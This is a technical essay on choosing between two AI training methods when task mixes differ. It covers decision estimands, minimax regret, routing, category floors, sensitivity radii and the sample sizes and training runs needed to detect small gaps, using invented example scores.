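A developer with two training methods may have to pick one model for everybody, assign a model to each kind of request, limit the losses in a sensitive category, or publish a finding about what a method does. These decisions need different estimands, so A can be the better choice for one purpose and B for another, even with the same scores. The table applies each estimand to the invented methods, whose effects are +4 for chat, −3 for coding and −6 for hazardous requests.

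| Decision | Estimand | Result for the invented methods |
|---|---|---|
| One model, known mix | D(q) on that mix | B leads by 1.05 on the deployment mix |
| One model, uncertain mix | D(q) on the expected mix | A leads if expected chat is above 45% |
| A guarantee over a set of mixes | Lowest score or largest regret in the set | B, if chat is between 30% and 50% |
| A model for each category | The sign of each dₖ | A for chat, B for the rest |
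| A limit on losses in one category | dₖ in that category | A fails a 2-point limit on hazardous requests |
| A claim about what a method does | All the dₖ | +4, −3 and −6 |

The first three rows assume that the choice of method doesn't change the task mix. The second and third also assume that hazardous requests stay at 5 per cent.

### One model for a known mix

If every user will get the same model and the developer knows what they will ask, the relevant estimand is the target-weighted comparison, with q set to the deployment shares. B leads by 1.05 points on the deployment mix of 30/65/5, so the developer should choose B, even though A leads by the same amount on the benchmark mix.

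Even on the benchmark mix of 60/35/5, A's lead disappears if a point on coding is worth twice as much to customers as a point on anything else. The weighted effects are then +2.40, −2.10 and −0.30, which sum to zero. If a point on coding is worth more than twice as much, B is the better choice.

Running costs can also change which agent is the best choice. Huang scored four agents on tau2-bench by success rate minus a penalty proportional to the cost per run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, but o4-mini scored higher once the penalty reached about 5.1 percentage points per dollar.

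A small lead may not justify replacing a model already in use. When the cost of switching is unknown, Huang requires a lead of at least 2 points and adequate precision before naming a practical winner. Neither invented method meets that standard on either mix. But a developer with no model yet must pick one, and a lead of 1.05 points is reason enough to pick B.

### One model for an uncertain mix

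Developers often have to choose before they know who their users will be. Write Q for the unknown mix. Because D is a weighted sum, its expected value is

E[D(Q)] = Σ E[Qₖ]dₖ = D(E[Q]).

The developer can therefore calculate D once, at the average of the possible mixes, and ignore how widely the mixes vary around it. For the invented methods, the gap is 7c − 3.15, where c is the chat share, so A is better when the expected chat share is above 45 per cent.

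This rule can favour the method that will probably turn out worse. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that chat will make up 40 per cent of the work, and a 40 per cent chance that it will make up 60 per cent. B would lead by 0.35 points in the first case, and A would lead by 1.05 in the second. The expected chat share is 48 per cent and A's expected lead is 0.21 points, so the rule favours A even though B is more likely to be the better method.

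Delaying the choice until the mix is known may be worthwhile. If the benchmark mix and the deployment mix are equally likely, the expected chat share is 45 per cent and the two methods have the same expected score. A developer who waited and then chose the better method would score 1.05 points higher half the time than one who committed to either method now, an average gain of about half a point.

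The rule fails if the developer's payoff isn't proportional to the score. Suppose a contract requires an average of at least 67 points. Both methods pass on the benchmark mix, but on the deployment mix B scores 67.70 and A scores only 66.65. If the two mixes are equally likely, the methods have the same expected score, but the developer has a 50% chance of breaching the contract with A and no chance with B.

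The effects must also stay the same as the mix changes. Suppose A leads on chat by 3 points when chat makes up 60 per cent of the work and by 5 points when it makes up 30 per cent. This could happen if the extra chat is simple questions that both models answer well. If the two cases are equally likely, chat's average share is still 45 per cent and A's average lead on chat is still 4 points, but B is now expected to lead by 0.15 points overall.

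### A guarantee over a set of mixes

The developer of a new product may have no credible expected mix, only a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews rules for choosing when no probability distribution seems credible. The least controversial rule is to reject any dominated option, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. This rule doesn't help if chat could be 30 to 50 per cent of the work, because each method is better on part of that range.

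A developer could then use maximin, which picks the method whose lowest average over the range of mixes is higher. The main alternative is minimax regret, which picks the method whose largest regret is smaller. A method's regret on a given mix is the best method's average on that mix minus its own.

| Chat share | A's average | B's average | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.65 | 67.70 | 1.05 | 0 |
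| 50% | 72.05 | 71.70 | 0 | 0.35 |

Both rules pick B, whose lowest average is 67.70 compared with A's 66.65, and whose largest regret is 0.35 compared with A's 1.05.

The two rules give different answers if chat could be as high as 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, A would average 77.45 and B 75.70, so B's largest regret rises to 1.75 and minimax regret picks A. Maximin still picks B, because both methods have their lowest average at 30 per cent chat, where coding is most common, and coding is the hardest category for both.

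In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show how unavoidable difficulty distorts a worst-case rule. In their example, someone must estimate a mean without knowing which of two sources the data will come from. One source always gives 0.1. The other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, and the table shows their expected squared errors.

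| Estimate | Error, constant source | Error, random source | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule picks 0.6, which lowers the error by 0.03 on the random source but raises it by 0.21 on the constant one. It picks 0.6 because even a perfect estimate of the mean has an error of 0.25 on the random source. A category that is very hard for both training methods can distort a worst-case comparison in the same way. Regret avoids this distortion by subtracting the unavoidable error.

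Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where minimax regret does badly. Three models have errors of 0, 0.5 and just over 0.5 on one kind of data, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimax regret picks the second model, although the third is almost as good on the first kind of data and far better on the second. This happens because the first model's perfect score gives the other two a large regret on the first kind of data. Without the first model, which neither rule would choose, minimax regret picks the third. Anyone comparing several training methods this way should first remove those that nobody would use.

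Maximin makes sense for a promise about the score itself, such as the contract above. Minimax regret is usually better for choosing between methods, because difficulty that the methods share cancels out. But either rule can depend heavily on the ends of the range. With two methods and one uncertain share, minimax regret depends only on the midpoint of the range, and A is the choice if that midpoint is above 45 per cent chat. Raising the upper end from 50 to 61 per cent changes the choice from B to A, even if a mix with that much chat is very unlikely.

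A set of possible mixes is usually infinite, but when the score is a mean, the developer needs to check only the set's corners. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, uses the fact that, over all blends of a few given mixes, a weighted sum takes its highest and lowest values at the given mixes themselves. The largest regret also occurs at a corner, because regret is the largest of several such sums. Suppose chat could be 30 to 50 per cent of the work and hazardous requests 2 to 10 per cent, with coding making up the rest. This set has four corners, and the gap is 7c − 3h − 3, where h is the hazardous share.

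| Chat | Hazardous requests | Coding | D(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 68% | −0.96 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | −1.20 |
| 50% | 2% | 48% | +0.44 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | +0.20 |

A's largest regret is 1.20 and B's is 0.44, so B is still the minimax-regret choice. A method that led at all four corners would lead on every mix in the set. Checking only the corners isn't valid for AUROC, because a method can lead at both ends of a range and trail in the middle.

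Developers who can run both models may be able to reduce the largest regret further by splitting the traffic at random. Manski's formula gives each method a share proportional to the other's largest regret. With chat between 30 and 50 per cent, A gets 0.35/(0.35 + 1.05), or 25 per cent of the requests, and B gets 75 per cent. The largest regret falls to about 0.26 points, compared with 0.35 for B alone. Manski defends such splits as diversification, since they limit the loss from choosing the wrong method. But users may dislike getting different models for the same request, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent planners from dividing a population this way.

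The split also implies beliefs that the developer may not hold. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use the result that a minimax rule is generally also the best rule for someone with one particular set of probabilities, called the least favourable prior. Here, that prior gives a 75 per cent chance to a chat share of 50 per cent and a 25 per cent chance to a share of 30 per cent, which makes the two methods equally good on average. A developer who thinks the two shares are equally likely expects B to lead by 0.35 points, and so expects to lose about 0.09 points by sending a quarter of the requests to A. Lim and Park show that people who adopt a minimax rule may reasonably want to abandon it after seeing data, which could easily happen here after the first month of usage logs.

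Training raises a similar problem because a model fitted to pooled data fits the mix of groups in those data. In simulations, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found that a pooled estimate's worst-case regret rose substantially as the mix shifted, and that the estimate was more sensitive to the shift than three alternatives.

### Routing each category to the better method

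A random split ignores what each request is about. If the developer can tell the categories apart, each category can go to the method that handles it better, which gives an average of

V(q) = Σ qₖ max(aₖ, bₖ).

In the invented example, chat goes to A and everything else to B. On the deployment mix, the average is 0.30 × 84 + 0.65 × 60 + 0.05 × 94 = 68.90, which is 1.20 points better than B alone and 2.25 better than A alone. Only the signs of the within-category effects determine the routing, though the mix affects how much the developer gains from it.

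Routing gains the most over the better single model when the pooled comparison is a tie. When chat makes up 45 per cent of the task mix, A and B have the same average, but routing beats both by 1.80 points. A developer who saw only the tie might conclude that the methods were interchangeable and discard one.

Routers make mistakes. On the deployment mix, the router's gain over B alone falls by about 0.035 points for each percentage point of requests misrouted in every category. At an error rate of about 35 per cent, the router would do no better than B alone. The gain also has to justify the cost of maintaining two models.

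Manski (2013), in *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data*, proves that choosing the best treatment within each observable group gives the highest possible average. Dividing people into finer groups can never lower that average when the effects are known, but it creates more opportunities for error when they are unknown. If the developer mistook the worse model for the better one in each category, and so sent chat to B and the rest to A, the average on the deployment mix would be 65.45, which is 1.20 points below A alone, the worse of the two single models.

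Overall averages reveal very little about the effects of giving different groups different treatments. Manski's example is the Perry Preschool Project, a randomized trial with low-income children in Michigan, where 67 per cent of those who received the programme finished high school by age 19, compared with 49 per cent of those who didn't. Suppose that 30 per cent of children have a trait that a social worker can see but the trial didn't record. If only the other 70 per cent receive the programme, the overall graduation rate could be anywhere from 37 to 97 per cent under Manski's bounds. A developer who knows only the overall benchmark scores of two models has the same problem when deciding whether to route different kinds of task to different models.

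Even category scores may not be enough to make the choice. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a company that knows each workload's traffic and each model's price, but not how well each model performs on each workload. In their experiments, the available evidence often didn't determine which model should get which workload. Scoring a larger random sample of requests can't remove all the uncertainty, because random sampling doesn't make the scoring itself more accurate.

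Imprecise scores can still be enough to decide which model gets which workload. If A's lead on chat could be anything from 1 to 7 points and prices are equal, chat should go to A. Khosravi and Huo therefore direct further testing to the pairs of models and workloads that could still change the assignment. On paid software tasks, they found that getting better information about quality saved more money than optimizing the assignment further with the same information.

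### A floor in one category

In an average, gains in one category can offset losses in any other. On the benchmark mix, A's 6-point deficit on hazardous requests lowers its overall score relative to B by only 0.30 points, which a half-point advantage on chat would offset. A developer who finds that trade-off unacceptable can set a floor, for example by rejecting any method that scores more than 2 points below B on hazardous requests. The estimand is then the effect in that category, and A fails whatever its average. The developer can use D(q) to compare any methods that pass.

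Increasing the weight on hazardous requests isn't equivalent to setting a floor, because even when the weight is high enough to put B ahead, a larger lead on chat would put A ahead again. If chat and coding keep their benchmark ratio, B leads only if hazardous requests get more than 19 per cent of the total weight, nearly four times their actual share.

A 2-point limit on the loss in every category would also limit the overall loss to 2 points for any mix, since a method can't trail by more overall than it does in its worst category. A limit on hazardous requests alone is much weaker and allows A's 3-point loss on coding.

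The main objection to floors is that they are all-or-nothing. A method that lost 1.9 points on hazardous requests would pass, while one that lost 2.1 would fail even if it gained 20 points on everything else. A floor is defensible where the harm is severe, irreversible or illegal. For ordinary categories a weight is usually better, because it lets a large gain make up for a small loss.

A minimum set relative to another method's score may also be too low. Here, the 2-point limit requires a score of at least 92 because B scores 94. If B scored 70, the same limit would allow a score of 68. If the score itself matters, the developer should also set an absolute minimum.

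Routing might let the developer keep A for chat without breaching the floor. If the router mistakenly sends a share e of the hazardous requests to A, the system's score on hazardous requests is 94 − 6e, which is at or above the floor if e is no more than a third. But this assumes that the misrouted requests are typical. They are probably the best disguised, and A could do far worse on them than its average of 88.

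### What a method does

Researchers usually want a finding about a training method to apply beyond one benchmark. "A improves scores by 1.05 points" is true only for the benchmark's task mix and other mixes that give the same total. The three within-category effects are more useful because readers can weight them by each category's share of their own tasks, provided the effects are stable.

Manski's 2026 paper discusses the psychologist Donald Campbell's distinction between internal and external validity. A study has internal validity if its findings are credible for the population studied, and external validity if they also carry over to a population of interest. A large benchmark can estimate A's average lead on its own mix very precisely, but A could trail on average on a different mix. Manski criticises researchers who prefer a quantity they can estimate exactly to one that matters for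 a decision. Category effects with wider margins of error are often more useful to readers than a precise average over a mix that none of them have.

### How far the mix has to move

A researcher who reports an average can also report how easily a change in the mix would reverse it. Huang's sign-flip radius is the smallest change in the category shares that removes the leader's advantage. If q⁰ is the original mix and A leads on it, the radius is

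ρ = min Σ |qₖ − q⁰ₖ|, over all mixes q with D(q) ≤ 0.

The sum of absolute differences is the L1 distance. The calculation includes only categories in which both methods have results. If A wins in all of them, no mix reverses the result, so the radius is infinite. Replacing the zero with a practical margin gives the distance at which A's lead falls to that margin.

The radius here is the distance at which A loses its lead when weight moves from its best category, chat, to its worst, hazardous requests. Each percentage point moved reduces A's lead by 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 points, so moving 10.5 percentage points removes its lead of 1.05. The L1 distance is 0.21 because it counts both the share removed from chat and the share added to hazardous requests. A therefore leads on every mix less than 0.21 away from the benchmark's. Beyond that distance, the result depends on the direction of the change.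 For example, A still leads by 2.45 points on a mix of 80/15/5, which is 0.40 away.

The smallest change in task mix that reverses the ranking may be implausible. In this case, hazardous requests would have to rise from 5 to 15.5 per cent while coding stayed at 35 per cent. A coordinated attempt to misuse the product could cause this, but ordinary growth in coding is a more likely threat to A's lead. If only the chat and coding shares change, 15 percentage points would have to move from chat to coding to reverse the ranking.

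Another measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/q⁰ₖ), which counts a change in a category's share from 5 to 15 per cent as much larger than one from 35 to 45. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) uses it to find the smallest shift that brings a statistic to zero. The table compares three mixes on which A and B tie.

| How the mix changes | Chat / coding / hazardous | L1 distance | KL divergence |
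|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 distance | 49.5 / 35 / 15.5 | 0.21 | 0.080 |
| Chat to coding only | 45 / 50 / 5 | 0.30 | 0.049 |
| Smallest KL divergence | 46 / 46 / 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 |

Of the three ties, the one caused by a surge in hazardous requests is the farthest from the original task mix by KL divergence. The nearest combines a large rise in coding requests with a small rise in hazardous ones, which seems a more realistic way for A to lose its lead.

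Gupta and Rothenhäusler convert the smallest divergence into an s-value, e to the power of minus the divergence, so values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. If only the category shares can change, the s-value of A's lead is about 0.96. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on how much change one expects. They also calculate s-values for Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with almost identical regression slopes and p-values. These range from 0 to 0.63, so equally significant results can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to a change in the data.

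*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns that a very small change in the data can usually reverse a result if any kind of change is allowed, and recommends restricting the changes considered. A developer who is confident that hazardous requests will stay below 7 per cent can include that limit in the calculation. The nearest mix at which the methods tie is then about 45.9/47.1/7, and the radius grows from 0.21 to about 0.28.

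*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers measures of this kind more intuitive than worst-case scores, because the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how large a shift to allow. This helps with a published benchmark, whose readers have many different mixes. A developer who knows the likely range of mixes should use that range, since the radius doesn't show whether the mixes that reverse the result are likely. Huang stresses that the radius has no probabilistic or causal interpretation, so a value of 0.21 is not a 21 per cent chance of reversal. Radii based on different distance measures also aren't comparable, so the radius of 0.00426 he obtained on tau2-bench, using a distance based on task descriptions, means little on its own.

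### Pooled scores and category reports

A pooled score has the advantage of ranking the methods even when the three within-category effects have different signs. Readers who get only those effects may weigh them by intuition, without saying or even knowing what weights they used. Stating the task mix at least lets readers criticize the weights.

Pooled scores are also less noisy, because every test item contributes to one estimate. Hait compares computing a single interval for the average with combining separate category intervals that must all hold at once. With J equally important and equally variable categories, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide, so reaching a conclusion takes on the order of J times as many tests. In his simulation with four categories, the single-interval design needed a median of 965 paired tests to determine which system was better, while the best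 design with separate intervals needed 4,520.

The case for a pooled design is strong when the only question is which method is better on one known mix. The case for withholding the category results is much weaker, because a researcher can base the main conclusion on the pooled interval and still publish the category estimates as less certain supporting evidence. Extra testing by category is necessary only for someone who needs a guarantee in each category or wants to choose the mix after seeing the data.

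The risk of selective reporting is another argument for pooling. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tests 20 categories independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, which the researcher could report as the main finding. But pooling also allows selection, because the researcher can choose the weights after seeing the results. In the invented example, A's supporters could report the benchmark mix and B's supporters the equal-category average, and both could give a reasonable-sounding justification. Fixing the categories and the mix in advance prevents both kinds of selection, provided that the researcher publishes the results for every category, including those where the favoured method lost.

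## How is the chosen comparison estimated, and how many test items does it need?

Once the categories and the target mix are fixed, the evaluator must estimate the comparison from a limited number of test items and training runs. The calculation is short, but the invented methods differ by only about one point, and measuring a gap that small takes far more data than many benchmarks contain.

### From a target to an interval

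The evaluator first writes down the target mix, the categories and the scoring rule, then checks common support. Huang calls a comparison unsupported if the target mix gives weight to a category where one method has no results.

An evaluator can sometimes choose between methods even when a category is missing. Suppose nobody ran method A on hazardous requests, where B scores 94. A's score there could be anything from 0 to 100, so the effect could be anything from −94 to +6. On the deployment mix, chat and coding contribute 0.30 × 4 − 0.65 × 3 = −0.75 points, and hazardous requests add between −4.70 and +0.30, so B wins even if A scores 100 on hazardous requests. On the benchmark mix, the total could be anything from −3.35 to +1.65, so either method could win. The evaluator then has to run the missing tests, model the missing scores or drop the category from the target. Dropping it changes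 the estimand, so the evaluator should report the change with the result.

The evaluator then scores both methods on the same items. Let d̂ₖ be the average of A's score minus B's over the nₖ items in category k, and let sₖ be the standard deviation of those differences. Direct standardization gives

D̂(q) = Σ qₖd̂ₖ, with standard error √(Σ qₖ²sₖ²/nₖ).

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The formula assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same passage or faults in the same repository are not. A bootstrap recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. It can allow for this dependence by resampling whole groups of related items.

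In one simulation, Huang tested four agents on a benchmark split 45/30/5/20 across four categories, while the target mix weighted them equally. Standardizing cut the average error in an agent's estimated success rate from 1.84 percentage points to 1.28. The evaluator also needs the interval before concluding that the target mix matters. In another simulation, one agent led in every category, but a rule based only on point estimates wrongly classified the result as dependent on the target mix in 47 of 300 trials. A rule that allowed for sampling error classified 99.7 per cent of the trials correctly.

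### Importance weights and effective sample size

An evaluator can get the same estimate by giving each item an importance weight, which is its category's share in the target divided by its share in the sample:

wₖ = qₖ/pₖ, where pₖ = nₖ/N.

The weighted mean of the N paired differences is then D̂(q). To move 1,000 items from the benchmark mix to the deployment mix, the evaluator uses these weights:

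| Category | Items | Weight per item | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 600 | 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 | 300 |
| Coding | 350 | 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 | 650 |
| Hazardous requests | 50 | 0.05/0.05 = 1.00 | 50 |

Unequal weights waste information, because the estimate now depends heavily on 350 coding items. Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ² = N/Σ(qₖ²/pₖ),

where i runs over items. Here it is 1,000/(0.150 + 1.207 + 0.050), or about 711. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 711 items collected in the deployment proportions, provided that the differences are equally variable in every category. Equal category weights would leave only about 367, because the 50 hazardous items would carry a third of the total weight.

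Reweighting is usually worth the loss of precision. With 1,000 items, if the methods disagree on 20 per cent of them, reweighting raises the standard error from 1.41 points to 1.67. But without reweighting, the estimate for the deployment mix would have a bias of 2.10 points, however many items the benchmark had. The unweighted estimate would have a smaller typical error at 1,000 items only if its bias were below about 0.9 points.

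### Small gaps need many items

Suppose each answer is simply right or wrong, so the paired difference is +1, 0 or −1. Its variance is the share of items on which the methods disagree minus the square of the gap. If they disagree on 20 per cent of items and differ by 1.05 points, the variance is 0.20 − 0.0105², which is still almost exactly 0.20. To detect the gap with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance that the 95 per cent interval excludes zero), the evaluator needs

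n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20/0.0105²,

or about 14,200 paired items. A 2-point gap would need about 3,900 and a 5-point gap about 620. Detecting B's 1.05-point lead on the deployment mix by reweighting benchmark items would take about 20,000, because each item is worth only 0.71 of an item collected in the right proportions.

The assumed disagreement rate is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance on most tests is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. A's accuracy of 74.75 per cent gives a variance of 0.19. Testing each method on a separate set of items would roughly double the variance, so each set would need about 27,000 items.

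Wang separates two kinds of noise in the paired difference. Data noise comes from which questions the benchmark contains, and prediction noise comes from chance variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with unpaired scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over many answers to each question.

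Averaging several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed but takes more computing. If prediction noise makes up four-fifths of the 0.20 variance, which fits Wang's measurements on the mathematics test MATH500, an evaluator who averages ten answers per question would need about 4,000 questions instead of 14,200. Each model would then have to produce about 40,000 answers. This is worthwhile when questions are hard to write and answers are easy to score.

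A developer who must choose a method anyway may accept much weaker evidence. With 1,000 items and negligible run-to-run variation, the method that scores higher on the benchmark mix is the better one about 77 per cent of the time.

### More items can't replace more runs

A method's score often varies enough between training runs to matter, so a single run may be above or below the method's average. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points for both methods and the developer trains each once, this variation alone gives the difference between them a standard error of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85 points, and adding test items does not reduce it.

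With 14,200 items, the total standard error is √(0.37² + 0.85²), or 0.93 points. Including the variation between runs lowers the chance of detecting the 1.05-point gap from 80 per cent to about 20 per cent. An analyst who ignored that variation would declare a winner between two equally good methods about 43 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

This allowance is necessary if the claim is about the methods or the developer plans to train again. A developer who will deploy one of the two tested models only needs to know which one is better, and any effect of luck in training is part of that model's quality.

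Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a formula for the number of runs. For 80 per cent power it becomes

r ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84)σ/Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gap. With σ = 0.6 and Δ = 1.05, each method needs six runs even if the number of test items is unlimited.

Their own results varied much more between training runs. They trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The test items were the same each time and the model always gave its most probable answer, so the whole spread came from training. They calculated that, for 90 per cent power, they would need about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. Two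 similar scores and one much lower one also look more like an occasional failed run than ordinary scatter, which makes any formula based on a normal distribution doubtful.

Other reported standard deviations vary widely, and 0.6 points is towards the low end. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two starting points for reinforcement learning on a model that reads images, and reports standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points over three runs each. *InstructReplay* (2026), which tests ways of teaching a model new facts without damaging its other behaviour, reports values from 0.35 to 5.29. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), most are between 0.8 and 3.1, but one method's three runs on a single test ranged from 68.4 to 83.2 per cent.

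Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3.8. In *PRIOR*, the better starting point won all three runs, by 2.11 points on average, but Welch's 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in means runs from about −0.5 to +4.7. The evidence in *InstructReplay* is stronger because its method beat two rivals in 35 of 36 run-by-run comparisons across six settings.

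Small test sets can also exaggerate the variation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) scores each of five fine-tuned models on only 200 to 245 answers and notes that the spread in their scores reflects both differences in training and chance in the evaluation.

Category scores often vary more between runs than the overall average. One starting point in *PRIOR* had a standard deviation of 1.08 points overall but 3.36 on questions about scientific charts. In the Greek experiment, the logic score fell from 56.2 to 35.6 when the seed changed. Reweighting towards an unstable category can therefore make the average vary more between runs. An evaluator should calculate D̂(q) for every run and measure the spread of those values, rather than reuse the spread from the benchmark mix.

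### Where to spend the items

An evaluator who hasn't collected the items yet can avoid most of the loss from reweighting. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule gives the most precise estimate of D(q) for a fixed budget:

nₖ ∝ qₖσₖ/√cₖ,

where σₖ is the true standard deviation of the paired differences in category k and cₖ is the cost of an item. Categories get more items if they matter more or vary more, and fewer if they cost more.

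Suppose the invented methods disagree on 14 per cent of chat items, 30 per cent of coding items and 20 per cent of hazardous requests, or about 20 per cent of the benchmark mix overall. The table shows how many items each plan needs to detect B's 1.05-point lead on the deployment mix with 80 per cent power, ignoring variation between runs.

| Plan | Chat / coding / hazardous | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
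| Equal numbers | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 29,800 |
| Benchmark proportions | 60 / 35 / 5 | 27,900 |
| Deployment proportions | 30 / 65 / 5 | 17,500 |
| Neyman allocation | 23 / 73 / 5 | 17,000 |

Most of the saving comes from sampling in the deployment proportions, which doesn't require knowing the variances. Neyman's rule saves only another 3 per cent here. Differences in item cost can matter more. If a coding item costs four times as much as the others, the best plan has 57 per cent coding items instead of 73 per cent.

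When one set of items has to serve two target mixes, Hait shows that the largest importance weight can be made as small as one plus half the L1 distance between the mixes, but no smaller. For the benchmark and deployment mixes, this minimum is 1.30. The plan that achieves it takes the larger of the two target shares in each category and rescales them to sum to one, which gives a split of about 46/50/4. With 1,000 items, the effective sample size is about 917 for the benchmark mix and 905 for the deployment mix.

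A test designed to estimate the average effect can have too few items to check a limit on one category. In a 1,000-item test, Neyman's rule allocates about 45 items to hazardous requests, so the estimated effect there has a standard error of 6.6 points. A one-sided 5 per cent test needs about 760 hazardous items to have 80 per cent power to show that A's 6-point deficit breaches a 2-point limit. An evaluator who needs to check that limit should deliberately collect that many hazardous items and use importance weights to reduce their influence on the average.

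### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Evaluators often check results as they arrive, hoping to stop early. An ordinary confidence interval isn't valid for this because each look adds another chance of a false result. Hait simulated two equally good systems and stopped whenever the lower end of an ordinary 95 per cent interval rose above zero. This produced a false winner in 16.4 per cent of 10,000 trials, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single planned look. A confidence sequence corrects for repeated looks by using wider intervals. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that they all contain the true difference, however often the evaluator looks.

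If the evaluator cares about a single target mix, the simplest design is to draw each item's category at random, with probabilities equal to the target shares. Each paired difference is then an unbiased estimate of D(q), and one pooled confidence sequence is enough. A stratified design instead keeps a separate confidence sequence for each of J categories and combines them into an interval for D(q).

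When the J categories have equal weights and equal variances, the stratified interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one. With N items in total, the pooled interval has a half-width of about r/√N, where r depends on the confidence level. Each category gets only N/J items, so its half-width is at least r/√(N/J) = r√(J/N). Averaging J equal half-widths gives the same value, which is √J times the pooled half-width. The stratified interval is wider because averaging the half-widths allows for every category being off by its maximum in the same direction, whereas chance errors in different categories partly cancel in the pooled estimate.

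The true penalty is larger because all J intervals must hold at the same time, so each one needs a higher confidence level. With four categories and a single look at normally distributed data, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.50, and the combined interval is about 2.5 times as wide as the pooled one. Matching the pooled precision would take about 6.5 times as many items.

In return, the category intervals remain valid for any weights, including ones chosen after seeing the results. That can be a worthwhile tradeoff for a benchmark whose readers all have different task mixes.

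A middle option is to list a few possible mixes in advance. Hait compared how many test items the options need by resampling two language models' recorded answers to MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects. Of the three listed mixes, one weighted subjects equally, one weighted them by number of questions, and one gave extra weight to science and mathematics.

| What the evaluator wants to establish | Median paired items |
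|---|---|
| The leader on one listed mix | 185 to 205 |
| The same leader on all three mixes and every blend of them | 285 |
| An interval for each of the three mixes | 445 |
| An interval for each of the 57 subjects | 24,000 to 30,400 |

The second guarantee doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, which would require more test items. The evaluator can wrongly announce that one model leads on every mix only if a test gives a false positive on at least one mix where that model doesn't lead, and that test has an error rate of at most 5 per cent.

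These numbers are specific to a pair of models about 10 points apart. The second and third rows also use sampling plans tuned using the full data, so a real evaluator would probably need more items. The last row combines the intervals in a deliberately cautious way, and Hait points to a sharper stratified test for evaluators who need only the overall result. The large gap between the last row and the others is therefore a reason to avoid requiring 57 guarantees when they aren't needed, but it doesn't mean that dividing a sample into categories wastes items by itself.

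The best allocation of items also depends on the design. When the stratified design adds up category intervals whose width depends on the variance, the number of items in each category should be roughly proportional to (qₖσₖ)^(2/3) if every item costs the same. For the invented methods on the deployment mix, this raises the hazardous share of the items from about 5 per cent to 10, because even a minor category needs enough items to keep its interval from becoming very wide.

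### Cheap signals and expensive labels

Expert grading is often the main cost, while a language model can judge every answer cheaply. But replacing the experts with a model is risky. In Huang's simulation, the average error was 1.28 points with expert labels and 4.01 with an uncorrected automatic judge, even after standardization, which adjusts for the task mix but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

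Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use the judge only to correct for an unlucky sample of expert labels. For a deployment-weighted score, their estimate is

Y_L − β(S_L − S_T).

Y_L is the average expert score on the labelled items, S_L is the judge's average on the same items, and S_T is the judge's average on all items. All three averages use the importance weights for the target mix. If the experts' average is 70, the judge's is 76 on the labelled items and 74 overall, and β is 0.5, the estimate is 70 − 0.5 × (76 − 74) = 69. The estimate is below the experts' average because the labelled items seem to have been slightly easy. If the judge is too generous by the same amount on every item, S_L and S_T rise equally and the estimate doesn't change. The analyst estimates β from the labelled items, and its value mainly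 affects the precision of the estimate.

When experts label a share π of the items, the method multiplies the variance by 1 − (1 − π)R², where R² is the share of the variation in expert scores that the cheap signals explain. If experts label 1,000 of 10,000 items and R² is 0.5, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,800 expert labels without the signals.

Comparing two methods is harder because the signals must explain the difference between the methods' scores on each item. A judge whose scores reflect only how hard each question is may explain very little of that difference. With an R² of 0.1, the same 1,000 labels give only the precision of about 1,100 labels without the signals.

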